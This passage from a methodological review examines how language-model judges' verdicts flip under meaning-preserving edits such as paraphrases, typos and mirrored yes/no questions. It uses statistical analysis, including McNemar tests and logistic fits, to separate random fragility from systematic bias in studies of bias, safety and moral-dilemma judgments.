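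Confidence did not indicate bias in the same way. The audit used BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, many of which can't be answered from the text provided. One question describes a neighbourhood with a rich part and a poor part and asks which people use drugs. The correct answer is "can't tell". The BBQ score is positive when a model's wrong answers tend to follow the stereotype, and zero when the model always declines to pick a group.

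For Clef and the smaller Clef-flash, this score was higher among confident answers than among unconfident ones in 20 of 22 comparisons, with eleven categories per model. For Jev, it was lower among confident answers in all eleven categories. For each of the other models, it was higher among confident answers in one to eight of the eleven categories.

Both patterns make sense if confidence reflects an item's distance from the decision boundary, regardless of what put the item there. Suppose a model has a constant bias of 2 toward borrowers, and edits disturb its scores with τ = 0.5. If the merits of a dispute favour the lender by 0.5, the score is +1.5, so the model wrongly decides for the borrower, and an edit flips that verdict only about 0.1% of the time. If the merits favour the lender by 2, the score is 0, which is on the boundary, so an easy case looks close and its verdict flips half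 the time.

On BBQ's unanswerable questions, the evidence favours neither group. If a model readily picks a group anyway, a strong stereotype can produce a confident answer, which would explain Clef's behaviour. Jev declines to pick a group on 99.5% of these questions. A stereotype has to overcome that default to change Jev's answer, so stereotyped answers will mostly appear where the two are nearly balanced and confidence is low. When asked whether a judge or a line cook speaks proper English, Jev correctly declined to choose, but the stereotype clearly showed in its probabilities, which were 0.64 for declining, 0.36 for the judge and zero for the cook.

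So sending low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer catches many of the unstable ones, but in Clef it would miss the most stereotyped answers. An ordinary accuracy check would do little to reveal this problem, because on the BBQ questions whose text does contain the answer, accuracy rose from 49% when confidence was below 0.5 to 97% when it was at least 0.9.

### A bias that hid fragility

A strong bias can also make a fragile model look stable. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) studied software that checks whether an AI agent, such as one handling credit applications, follows the rules. Ordinary code can settle some conditions, such as whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months. Others, such as whether a disclosure is adequate, need judgment. Rhodes asked four models to label each condition "decidable" or "judgment".

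Rhodes treated conditions on which the four models disagreed as borderline and those on which they agreed as controls, then reworded both kinds in two ways. In one, a separate language model wrote paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning. In the other, a fixed template added neutral wording around each condition, with no model involved. The table gives the percentage of conditions on which a model contradicted its own label.

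| Model | Paraphrase, borderline | Paraphrase, control | Template, borderline | Template, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 28% | 6% | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 8% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16% | 10% | 20% | 27% |

Random variation between reruns is much too small to explain the larger figures. When Rhodes repeated the original prompts months later, the three models whose versions had not changed reproduced between 97% and 99% of their labels. The rates overstate the effect of any single rewording, because each condition had several reworded versions and so several chances for a label to flip, but this applies to both borderline and control conditions.

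Opus behaved as fragility predicts under both kinds of rewording. Llama did not, and under templates it flipped more often on the controls. This may be because disagreement among four models is not a reliable measure of how close any one model is to its decision boundary. Two models with opposite biases will disagree about a condition even if both are far from their own boundaries. Of 231 conditions from European AI law and American financial guidance, Llama called 145 decidable and GPT-4o called 41.

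GPT-4o looked fairly stable under paraphrase, and the difference between 15% and 8% could be chance. Rhodes attributes this stability to a bias toward answering "judgment", which GPT-4o did for nearly every condition. All four models called 33 of the 231 conditions decidable, but GPT-4o gave that label to only 8 of the roughly 140 conditions on which the models disagreed. Its stability therefore doesn't show how well it distinguishes one condition from another.

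With the templates, GPT-4o no longer answered "judgment" almost everywhere, and it gave contradictory labels on 44% of the borderline conditions. Rhodes takes this as instability that the bias had concealed. That is plausible, though the templates may also have pushed GPT-4o toward "decidable". The direction of the flips would not show which explanation is right, because when a model starts with "judgment" almost everywhere, nearly all its flips have to be toward "decidable". Either way, the paraphrase result on its own would have been misleading, and a count of how often GPT-4o gave each label would have been a reason to suspect bias.

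### Flips on cases that people find clear

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) used human labels to decide which cases were clear. It studied models that read a safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". Each record in this comparison has two human labels, one made under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. A case was clear if the labels matched and ambiguous if they didn't.

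Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy and left the records unchanged. Three kinds of rewrite preserved the policy's meaning: rearranging sentences, substituting synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each of these rewrites kept six features of the policy, including its scope, its exceptions and how serious an act must be to count as unsafe. Weng and colleagues call these rewrites certified-equivalent. Two other kinds of rewrite, such as softening "must not" to "should avoid", were only nearly equivalent.

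Across four judge models, 53% to 72% of flips were on ambiguous cases or followed a nearly equivalent rewrite, and the researchers count these as explainable. Another 18% to 43% were on clear cases under certified-equivalent rewrites. The researchers treat this range as an upper bound because moving an exception to the front may make an obligation more prominent, even though the order of clauses should not matter. Without those rewrites, the range is 15.1% to 34.4%.

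These shares are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. DeepSeek-V3.2's sample had 100 clear cases and 50 ambiguous ones, and three of the five kinds of rewrite were certified-equivalent. If its flips had fallen at random, about 40% (two thirds of three fifths) would have been on clear cases under certified-equivalent rewrites, close to the actual 43%. So its flips show no sign of being concentrated in the ambiguous cases or the looser rewrites. GPT-5.4-mini's sample had equal numbers of clear and ambiguous cases, so chance would give about 30%, and the actual share was 18%.

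The shares also include rerun noise. For GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model that the researchers tested separately, 31% of flips under certified-equivalent rewrites were on clear cases. But these rewrites changed its verdicts slightly less often than rerunning the identical prompt did (by 0.8 percentage points), so its flips on clear cases may all be rerun noise.

A better measure is the flip rate above the noise floor. On clear cases, certified-equivalent rewrites produced rates of 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.7% for DeepSeek and, excluding replies the software could not read, 6.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. All four are too large to attribute to chance. On ambiguous cases, the rates were 3.8% for GPT-5.4-mini, 4.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.3% for DeepSeek, hardly different from their rates on clear cases.

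This differs greatly from the French results, where flips were many times more common among close questions. The most likely reason is that Yu and colleagues sorted questions by each model's own margin, while Weng and colleagues sorted cases by what people thought. Closeness also seems to depend on the model as much as on the case. For every pair of judges, fewer than a fifth of the cases that flipped in at least one flipped in both.

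### Ways of measuring the margin

Log-probabilities are the most direct measure when a provider returns them, but the same probability can correspond to different accuracy in different models. Yu and colleagues calculated how much to stretch or compress each model's log-probabilities so that they match its accuracy. On a question with two answers, their correction turns a raw 95% into about 78% for Gemma-3-27B and about 97% for Qwen3-32B, so using one cut-off for several models isn't safe. Sorting two-answer questions into quartiles within a model is safe, because the correction doesn't change their order.

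A model can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Gemma-3-4B gave wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 to nearly a quarter of the original French questions. In models that reason before answering, the final token's probability does not reflect any uncertainty in the reasoning.

Repeated sampling avoids that last problem because each run includes fresh reasoning. It requires a temperature above zero and a fair number of runs. An item that gets one verdict 80% of the time will give three matching verdicts in about half of all attempts, so three runs will put many uncertain items in the clear group.

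Agreement between runs does not show that the model had firm grounds for its answer. Rhodes had a model extract facts from records five times at temperature one, hoping that its answers would vary more where the extraction called for judgment. They did not, as the answers were perfectly consistent for 9 of the 13 decidable conditions and 5 of the 7 that needed judgment. For example, the model gave the same answer every time on whether the agent had given restructuring advice, which is a matter of interpretation. The sample is small, and the rigid output format may have suppressed variation.

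The confidence figure reported by a model or its provider may not be the probability of the chosen answer. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* reproduces a reply in which the model Laya gave "poor people" a probability of 0.83 but reported a confidence of 0.52. With a cut-off of 0.7, the answer counts as clear if judged by its probability and uncertain if judged by the reported confidence. When the options were swapped, Laya chose "rich people" with a probability of 0.84, so it picked the group listed first both times. Models that express their confidence in words tend to be overconfident, according to earlier research cited in the paper.

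Human disagreement is independent of the model under test. It is the right measure for testing whether a model is uncertain where people are, but it is a weak substitute for the model's margin. In a smaller test, Rhodes had a person sort 53 financial rules into those a fixed procedure could settle, those needing judgment, and an ambiguous middle group. The four models disagreed on 34% of all the rules and on 44.7% once the middle group was removed. Those percentages imply that the models disagreed on only one of the 15 ambiguous rules.

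The labels in Weng and colleagues' study are somewhat related to the models' scores. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a genuinely more lenient one, Gemini changed 50% of its verdicts on ambiguous cases and 30% on clear ones, where both human labels agreed. Even 30% is a lot, so many clear cases were evidently close enough to Gemini's decision boundary for a change of standard to reverse the verdict.

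### What flips on clear items add

When flips are concentrated among the items with the smallest margins, most of the shifts must be small compared with the spread of the margins, whether or not they share a direction. Flips on items with wide margins show that some shifts are large. They can also help separate a common push from effects specific to each item, because a push strong enough to flip clear items should also flip many closer ones. Suppose edits disturb scores with τ = 0.5, and one edit flips 6% of the disputes the borrower was losing by a margin of 2. Ordinary disturbances would flip about 3 in 100,000. A common push would have to be about 1.2 to produce the 6%, and it would also flip more than 90% of the disputes she was losing by 0.5. If most of those closer disputes don't flip, the edit must be having a large effect on a few disputes and little on the rest.

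The safety judges look more like this second case. Rewrites certified as equivalent flipped verdicts on clear and ambiguous cases at similar, low rates, and the flips did not all go the same way. In one clear case, an agent had republished public-health material. DeepSeek judged it safe in all three runs, but moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed the verdict to unsafe on copyright grounds. In another clear case, moving the exceptions changed a unanimous "unsafe" to "safe". Effects specific to each case would explain these results. The evidence is only suggestive because the human labels are a loose guide to the judges' margins.

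## Counting flips in each direction after harmless edits

Typing errors and missing commas give a judge no reason to favour either side. If the flips they cause go mostly one way, the edits may be introducing an unintended bias. Researchers who have counted the flips in each direction have found results ranging from extreme imbalance to almost perfect balance.

### Typos and verdicts of "neither"

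Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, found the most extreme imbalance. They built a benchmark called FABLE to test how messy spelling affects models used to detect social bias in text. Each item has a short context, two named people and a question that invites a stereotype. In one, two employees are working a double shift, one of them is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked the stamina. They combined 42 such questions with 91 pairs of names to make 3,822 items, and used responses written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. About half of the responses declined to choose, and the rest were split evenly between the two people.

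Four judge models read each response and decided whether it supported person A, person B or neither. They judged the clean response first and then versions with five kinds of noise:

- typos
- informal spelling with fillers such as "lol"
- missing punctuation and capitals
- informal spelling with particles from other varieties of English, such as "lah"
- typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation together

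Each kind of edit came in five intensities. The researchers consider an intensity of 0.3 closest to real user text, and at that intensity typos altered about 27% of the words. They compared each judge's verdicts with its own verdicts on the clean text, so a judge's usual leanings did not count as flips. The table shows the results for typos at 0.3. The overall flip rate also includes verdicts that moved from one person to the other.

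| Judge | Flip rate | "Neither" to a person | A person to "neither" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 | 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 | 1.3 |

Ryu and colleagues call it "fabricated" bias when a judge changes its answer from "neither" to a person. They counted how often a judge stopped withholding judgment, but did not check whether it had picked the person the stereotype would point to.

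The imbalance in Llama's verdicts does not depend on which words the noise altered. Across four random seeds for the combined noise, Llama moved from "neither" to a person between 253 and 288 times per seed and back at most four times. Light edits also produced an imbalance. Across the four judges, removing only a tenth of the punctuation led to 116 moves to a person and 46 back.

Unequal starting numbers cannot explain the imbalance either. Llama gave about 2,110 clean responses a verdict of "neither" and about 1,710 a verdict for a person. Typos flipped 11% of the "neither" verdicts and 0.1% of the verdicts for a person.

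### Whether damage alone would be symmetrical

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole response to conclude that it supports neither person, whereas a fragment can be enough for a verdict in favour of one. In their account, when typos make the whole harder to follow, the judge reaches a verdict too early, based on the fragments that are still readable. They argue that if noise merely degraded the text, flips would be symmetrical and would sometimes favour "neither". Yet across 100 combinations of judge, noise type and intensity, flips back to "neither" were in the majority only eight times, and never by a statistically significant margin.

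But degradation alone produces symmetrical flips only if verdicts near the boundary are about equally common on both sides. Suppose that 780 of Llama's "neither" verdicts lay half a τ from the boundary, where τ is the typical size of the disturbance, and that all its other verdicts lay three τ away. Random disturbances with no push in either direction would then flip about 242 verdicts from "neither" to a person and two back, which almost exactly matches the observed counts.

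Such a pile-up is plausible. A response that chooses a person often states the choice outright, which would put it far from "neither", while a response that declines to choose can still seem to favour one person. One of the paper's examples says there is no information about Debra Reeves's stamina, then adds that one of the employees was exhausted by noon, and never names the other person. The researchers chose Llama's responses for their balance between the three answers, and acknowledge that this may have favoured unusually ambiguous ones.

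No judge leaned significantly the other way, but this is weaker evidence against noise than it appears, because all four judges read the same responses. If those included many half-hearted refusals and few half-hearted choices, noise would tend to produce the same lean in every judge. The near-balance in GPT-5.4 does not count against noise either, because when scores are spread smoothly but unevenly, a smaller disturbance brings the two counts closer together. GPT-5.4 also had only 54 flips between "neither" and a person, so a significance test would miss a true 60:40 imbalance more often than not.

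Under combined noise, Llama moved from "neither" to person B 258 times and to person A only 30 times. It also moved from A to B 135 times and from B to A 48 times. Person A therefore ended up with 57 fewer verdicts than before, which is hard to explain if noise only makes the judge pick a person instead of "neither". Qwen3 fits that explanation better, with 72 moves from "neither" to A and 106 to B.

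Llama already favoured B on the clean text, choosing B for 29.7% of responses and A for 15.1%. GPT-5.4 divided the same responses almost evenly, with 24.5% for B and 25.6% for A. Ryu and colleagues suggest that noise amplifies the preference for B, but the typos may only expose an existing bias. A constant bias toward B narrows the margins of verdicts for A and widens the margins of verdicts for B. Random disturbances would then flip more verdicts from A to B than from B to A, even if the typos themselves did not favour B.

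Llama may favour the digit 1 or the second name rather than have a bias about people, because the judges answered with 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for neither. The researchers suggest reversing the names as a control. The answer format can affect the direction of flips. *Jagged Judges* (2026) challenged the verdicts of nine models and found that flips more often went toward the stricter answer when the models had two options, but toward the more permissive one when they rated the same items from 1 to 5.

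Ryu and colleagues also consider a sceptical reading of their results, in which noise reveals a bias in the response that the judge had overlooked. They reply that their edits never add, remove or reorder content words, and that the effect grows with the amount of damage and is greatest in the most fragile judges, as they would expect from degradation rather than better detection. This is a reasonable answer, but weakly held "neither" verdicts would produce the same pattern.

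The typos might also have changed the evidence. A refusal to choose can depend on a small word such as "don't", which a typo can garble. The researchers did not have people check that the edited passages kept their meaning.

### The measurement that would decide

FABLE records verdicts but not margins. Three of the four judges are open models, so researchers could read the probability of each answer directly and calculate the log-odds of "neither" against each person, before and after the typos. They should do this for all 3,822 responses, including those whose verdicts don't change.

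If the typos only disturb the log-odds at random, the average change should be about zero, and verdicts of "neither" should flip as often as verdicts for a person when their margins are equal. If the typos push judges toward choosing a person, the log-odds of "neither" should fall on average, even for responses where "neither" stays far ahead. If the typos weaken all the evidence in the text, as irrelevant text did in Wang and colleagues' picture questions, strong leanings in every direction should shrink toward the judge's default answer.

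### Testing an imbalance

Only items whose verdict changes, called discordant pairs, provide information about the direction of flips. If neither direction is more likely, each discordant pair is like the toss of a fair coin, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, as *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) explains.

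That paper also shows why the discordant pairs matter. It compared different methods of disputing a model's answers. In one model, two of these methods had overall flip rates within a percentage point of each other, but the questions that only one of them flipped were split very unevenly between the two, with an odds ratio of 0.30.

Suppose a researcher takes ten disputes like Anna's and writes each with 20 different pairs of names, making 200 accounts. Adding typos flips 14 verdicts, 11 in favor of the borrower and 3 in favor of the lender. Fourteen tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, 5.7% of the time.

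A common approximation squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, which here gives 8²/14, or 4.57. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the result is significant by this measure. A standard correction for small counts subtracts one from the difference before squaring it. That gives 7²/14, or 3.5, which is not significant.

In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared these versions of the test and found the exact test too cautious. They favour a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives a p-value of 3.5% here. The choice of test matters little for counts like 240 and 2, but it can determine whether a small experiment's result is significant, so researchers should choose the test before they see the data.

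### Flips that come from the same question

All of these tests assume that the flips are independent. Suppose eight of the 11 flips to the borrower came from a single dispute repeated with different names, and the other six flips, three in each direction, came from six different disputes. The eight flips are not separate tests of the typos, because the same story was close to the boundary each time. Counted by dispute, four flipped to the borrower and three to the lender, which is no evidence that the typos favor the borrower.

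An adjusted version of McNemar's test handles this by using the difference within each group. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used it because each patient and relative had answered several questions. When the groups are the same size, the test adds up the differences, squares the total and divides by the sum of the squared differences. In the bicycle example, the single dispute has a difference of 8 and six others have a difference of 1, three in each direction, so the result is 64/70, or 0.91, far below 3.84. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar adjustment for benchmarks that ask several questions about the same passage.

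Ryu and colleagues faced this problem because each of their 42 questions appears with 91 pairs of names, so they counted questions instead of responses. Under combined noise, Llama's moves to a person outnumbered its moves back in 41 questions and tied in one. For Qwen3 the split was 39 to 1 with two ties. For Gemma it was 14 to 6 with 22 ties, which could be chance. Each of the 14 names also appears in 13 pairs. The researchers acknowledge that a model accounting for both questions and name pairs would be better, but it is unlikely to overturn a split of 41 to 0.

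The imbalance is real for the two fragile judges, but a significance test can't show what caused it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) ran McNemar's test on judges' verdicts before and after adding features that might bias them. For almost every judge, the test found more flips in one direction than the other, and the paper concludes that the damage "reflects systematic bias rather than random noise". That may be correct, but the test rules out only equal numbers of flips in each direction, and noise can also produce unequal numbers.

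Dividing the number of flips by the number of starting verdicts of the same kind can still show which verdicts are most vulnerable. Under combined noise, the four judges in FABLE switched from "neither" to a person 102 times on questions about religion and 101 times on questions about disability. They had started with 997 "neither" verdicts on religion and 1,288 on disability, so the rates were 10.2% and 7.8%. Ethnicity ranked fifth of the seven categories by count but third by rate. Rates compare categories more fairly than counts do, although a high rate may only mean that more of the original "neither" verdicts were weak.

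### Edits that produce balanced flips

Some harmless edits flip answers about equally in both directions. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) reports that swapping easily confused words in multiple-choice questions changed around fifty answers in each model tested, with almost no net effect on accuracy. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the answer options on another test. In Spanish, 126 answers went from wrong to right and 124 from right to wrong.

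In English the split was 102 to 149, which chance would rarely produce. According to the paper, some correct answers had originally benefited from short, familiar phrasing. If so, the original wording favoured those answers, and the rewording removed that advantage. A directional count only compares two versions, and the original is not necessarily neutral.

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested a model that answers questions about pictures. Shifting the pictures turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, which they interpret as direct evidence of an unstable decision boundary. The difference would be barely statistically significant if every flip were independent, but the researchers shifted each picture several times, so the flips may not be independent. Rotating the pictures gave a less even split of 390 to 262.

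An edit can correct as many answers as it spoils and still bias the model towards one option. An edit that favoured the first option, for example, would correct some answers and spoil others. To detect such a bias, researchers have to count the flips towards each option.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, gave five models descriptions of emergency patients and asked for an urgency level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. They used 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name, and counted how often the woman received the less urgent level and how often the man did.

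DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned different urgency levels in 12.0% of the pairs, and the woman received the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 2.44). When the researchers removed the name, age and gender from both descriptions, 11.9% of the pairs still received different levels, but the ratio fell to 1.00. Gender therefore hardly changed the number of flips but had a large effect on their direction. Without those details, the two descriptions are practically identical, so the 11.9% is effectively a noise floor, which is high for a model running at temperature zero.

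A cluster of weakly held verdicts cannot easily explain DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15. Both descriptions in a pair were run once under the same conditions, so their verdicts should be equally noisy, and noise alone should cause about as many flips in one direction as in the other. This argument does not apply to FABLE, which always compares a clean version with a damaged one. DeepSeek's ratio is therefore better evidence of systematic bias than Llama's ratio of 120.

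Young and Matthews also changed the name and the gender separately. Giving patients a different name from the same gender and racial group changed 9.9% of DeepSeek's levels, with a ratio of 1.02. Changing only the gender changed 11.0%, with a ratio of 1.57. The same-gender name change is a matched control, although its ratio is harder to interpret because both versions have the same gender.

The control worked less well for Gemini-3-Flash. Changing only the name within the same group gave a ratio of 0.82, with a confidence interval that excluded 1, while changing only the gender gave 1.00. Each change alone flipped more verdicts (18.5% and 19.2%) than both together (11.7%). The researchers ran the descriptions with a single change through a different online service from the originals, so the switch may have caused some of these flips.

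## Reversed questions and swapped options

In a mirrored pair, researchers ask the same question in two ordinary forms, so that an irrelevant feature favours one side in the first form and the other side in the second. This avoids the unequal noise that complicates comparisons between clean and damaged texts.

### How a mirrored pair works

Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions about the stolen bicycle: "Do you approve of letting Anna off?" and "Do you oppose letting Anna off?" A verdict for Anna is a "yes" to the first question and a "no" to the second. Let p₊ be the probability of a verdict for Anna when "yes" favours her, and p₋ the probability when "no" favours her. If only the merits of the dispute mattered, p₊ and p₋ would be equal.

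Suppose the model answers "yes" to the first question in 40 runs out of 100 and "no" to the second in 90. Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model sides with Ben, and someone who asked only the second would conclude that it sides with Anna. Huang, whose study of moral dilemmas uses this design, combines the two probabilities:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 = 0.40 + 0.90 − 1 = +0.30

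b = p₊ − p₋ = 0.40 − 0.90 = −0.50

The judgment, z, and the push, b, both range from −1 to +1. A z of +0.30 corresponds to deciding for Anna in 65% of runs. A b of −0.50 means that a verdict for Anna is 50 percentage points less likely when it takes a "yes" than when it takes a "no". A pull toward "no" lowers p₊ and raises p₋, so it mostly cancels in their sum but remains in their difference. The merits of the dispute move both probabilities in the same direction, so their effect mostly cancels in the difference.

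Because of saturation, the cancellation is exact only in log-odds. The two answers have log-odds of −0.41 and +2.20, which average to the equivalent of 71%, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 65%. If the push is equal and opposite in the two forms, z always has the right sign but understates how strongly the model leans.

A model can contradict itself on a mirrored pair by answering "yes" to both questions or "no" to both. If random disturbances are the only cause and both forms are equally noisy, these two outcomes are equally likely. A model that decides for Anna 65% of the time on either form answers "yes" twice in 23% of attempts (0.65 × 0.35) and "no" twice in another 23%. In the example above, the figures are 4% and 54%. With equal noise, weakly held verdicts alone cannot produce the kind of imbalance that systematic bias does, however many there are.

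### Why a model says "no" to both

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported that models often give the same answer when asked whether they approve of an action and whether they oppose it, and do so far more than people do. Huang argues that this finding has several possible causes, because a bias toward the word "yes", toward its position on the page or toward affirming something would produce the same contradiction.

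To separate them, Huang used 20 established dilemmas on subjects such as sacrificing some people to save others, redistributing wealth and assisted dying. In each dilemma, one course of action accepts a harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered under various reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million separate requests.

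The first step was to ask each approve/oppose pair with the options in both orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". A bias toward a word stays the same when the order changes, but a bias toward a position shifts answers toward the other word. Half the sum of the two contrasts therefore gives the word effect, and half their difference gives the position effect.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off had the largest contrast. With "yes" first, b was −0.91, so the model answered "no" almost regardless of the question. With "no" first, b was about −0.48. The word effect was therefore −0.70, a strong pull toward "no", and the position effect was −0.21, a weaker pull toward whichever option came last. These sizes are uncertain because only 43% of the sets of four matched questions produced four readable answers.

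The second step separated the word "no" from the act of rejecting something. Huang now had the model answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the other way round, and combined this with both verbs and both orders to make eight versions. After the effects of letter and position cancel, a preference for affirming or rejecting remains, which Huang calls verdict attachment. For Sonnet 4.5 it was +0.04, indistinguishable from zero, so the model's bias was toward the word "no" and not toward rejecting proposals. The model also had a bias of about 0.40 toward the letter B, though this estimate is based on only 11 dilemmas.

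### A preference that appeared only with letters

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the ordinary yes/no questions, with a contrast of −0.08 and a word effect of −0.03. With letters as labels, its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest of any configuration. It tended to affirm both that it approved and that it opposed. The preference was nearly as strong when the labels were the digits 1 and 2 or plus and minus signs. A check that reversed only the questions and the printed order would have ranked Luna among the best models and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst.

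This preference did not appear in the yes/no questions, which is odd because "yes" also affirms. It seems more likely that something about answering in a code brings the preference out than that an opposite bias toward the word "no" cancelled it in those questions. When Huang used the Chinese words for yes and no as labels, Luna showed no bias toward either, and when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", it was biased toward "I do".

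The size of this bias also depends on the wording of the question. In a follow-up, Huang replaced the approve/oppose pairs with two complete questions about opposite actions, closer to the method of Cheung and her co-authors. Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and Luna instead showed a pull of −0.29 toward "no". Sonnet 4.5's contrast grew slightly, to −0.96. So the +0.42 is a real bias in the original set of prompts, but it doesn't show that Luna has a general tendency to affirm things.

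In the follow-up, Huang also measured rerun noise by sending identical prompts again three days to two weeks later. Luna changed 14% of its answers, compared with about 1% for Sonnet 4.5, but Luna's average judgment moved by only 0.001. Reruns changed many individual answers in no consistent direction, while changing the question's form shifted them systematically, so one model can be both fragile and biased.

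### The split is widest near the boundary

A constant push should separate the two members of a mirrored pair most on close dilemmas. To measure closeness separately from the yes/no answers, Huang had each model rate the two courses of action in 24 ways, varying the scale, its direction and the wording. A dilemma's score, θ, is the average rating of the greater-good course minus that of the rule-following course, and lies between −1 and +1. A dilemma's score typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 across the different ways of asking, while the dilemmas covered most of the range.

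Huang then fitted the logistic formula, σ((θ ± m)/s), to both members of each pair to find the push, m, and the transition width, s, that best reproduced a model's answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning, the word effect corresponded to m = −0.11 and s = 0.20. The table shows the probability of choosing the greater-good course, calculated from the formula with these values.

| Score θ | "Yes" means the greater-good course | "No" means the greater-good course | Difference b |
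|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4% | 12% | −0.08 |
| 0 | 36% | 64% | −0.27 |
| +0.5 | 88% | 96% | −0.08 |
| +0.8 | 97% | 99% | −0.02 |

The difference is largest at the decision boundary and shrinks on either side, but it never changes sign. Fragility alone would also produce the largest differences near the boundary, but some would be positive and others negative. In Sonnet 4.5's answers, Huang found a large difference near the boundary and a negligible one on dilemmas where the model clearly favored one option, always in the same direction.

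Closeness by itself did not produce such a split. By Huang's measure, all 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close for Sonnet 4.5, and 17 of them were close for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. Yet Sonnet 4.5 had a word effect of −0.70, while GPT-5.4-mini's was about zero. If closeness were enough to make a model answer "no", both models should have done so.

Huang uses GPT-5.4-mini as the example of a near-zero result that reflects robustness, because so many of its dilemmas were close. Even here the evidence is limited, since the fitted m of −0.03 has a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.09, which includes a push as large as Sonnet 4.6's. GPT-5.4-mini also had a verdict attachment of +0.22 when it answered with letters, so it was robust only to the words.

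Gemini 3 Flash had an equally small contrast for a different reason. Only three dilemmas were close for it, and the fit suggests that it had two sizeable pushes, one toward "no" and one toward the first option, but that they partly cancelled and saturation mostly hid them. The result for Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning is unresolved. Its transition width was 0.03, so it went from choosing a course 5% of the time to 95% of the time within about a tenth of the scale, and the data therefore put only loose limits on the push.

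Huang also used the m and s fitted to the old dilemmas to predict results for ten new ones with Claude Haiku 4.5, fixing the predictions before decoding the answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the actual one −0.49; for position, the figures were −0.37 and −0.32. However, the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, so errors on different dilemmas must have partly cancelled. For position, the old average would have been a more accurate prediction than the fit.

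All these estimates rest on at most 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer two about veterinary care. More than a million requests measure the answers to those dilemmas precisely but provide no evidence about others. Huang's own simulations suggest that the stated 95% intervals contain the true value only about 90% of the time. The fit also assumes that the two forms shift the score by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the word "oppose" made a model warier of the greater-good course as well as more likely to answer "no", the shifts would be unequal, and the fit would count part of the wording's effect as the model's judgment.

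### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning reduced the largest contrasts, from −0.91 to −0.22 in Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.32 to −0.04 in Opus 5. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning cut the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the word effect roughly unchanged. Some of that improvement may have nothing to do with reasoning. Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others, and a related measure of Sonnet 4.6's position effect halved over seven weeks even though the model's name and settings had not changed.

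In Luna, the yes/no contrast stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every reasoning level, while the model's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22. In GPT-5.4-mini, the contrast first worsened with more reasoning, from +0.01 to +0.19, then fell to +0.11.

A model may not reason even when its settings allow it. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of requests. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven tokens.

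In the fits for Haiku 4.5, the push shrank from −0.42 without reasoning to −0.17 with it, and the transition width shrank nearly as much, from 0.38 to 0.14. The split on a perfectly balanced dilemma depends only on the ratio of the two, so it barely changed, from 50 percentage points without reasoning to 54 with it. But the form of the question made a difference on a narrower range of dilemmas. Reasoning seems to have made the verdicts follow the model's ratings more closely, so that fewer dilemmas were close enough for the push to matter. This is tentative, because many of Haiku's answers with reasoning were saturated, which makes the fit less reliable.

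### Answers without a code

Perhaps the models answered "no" to both questions because they were neutral. A person can decline to approve of an action without opposing it. To check, Huang asked the models to describe in their own words what they would do, with no options to choose from. Two other models then recorded which of the two actions, if either, each model had chosen.

Of 23,035 answers, 97.5% committed to a course according to both recorders. The recorders never assigned an answer to opposite courses, and nearly all their disagreements were about whether the model had committed at all. So the models were willing to choose, at least when asked what they would do, and neutrality does not easily explain why Sonnet 4.5 said "no" so often. (A person can still pick a course under pressure without approving of it.)

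Across dilemmas, the free-text choices had a typical correlation of 0.87 with the models' ratings, and the same with z from the yes/no pairs. The models therefore did not contradict themselves for lack of any stable view. However, such a correlation depends heavily on the lopsided dilemmas and is weaker evidence about the close ones, where the push matters most.

### Swapping the order of two answers

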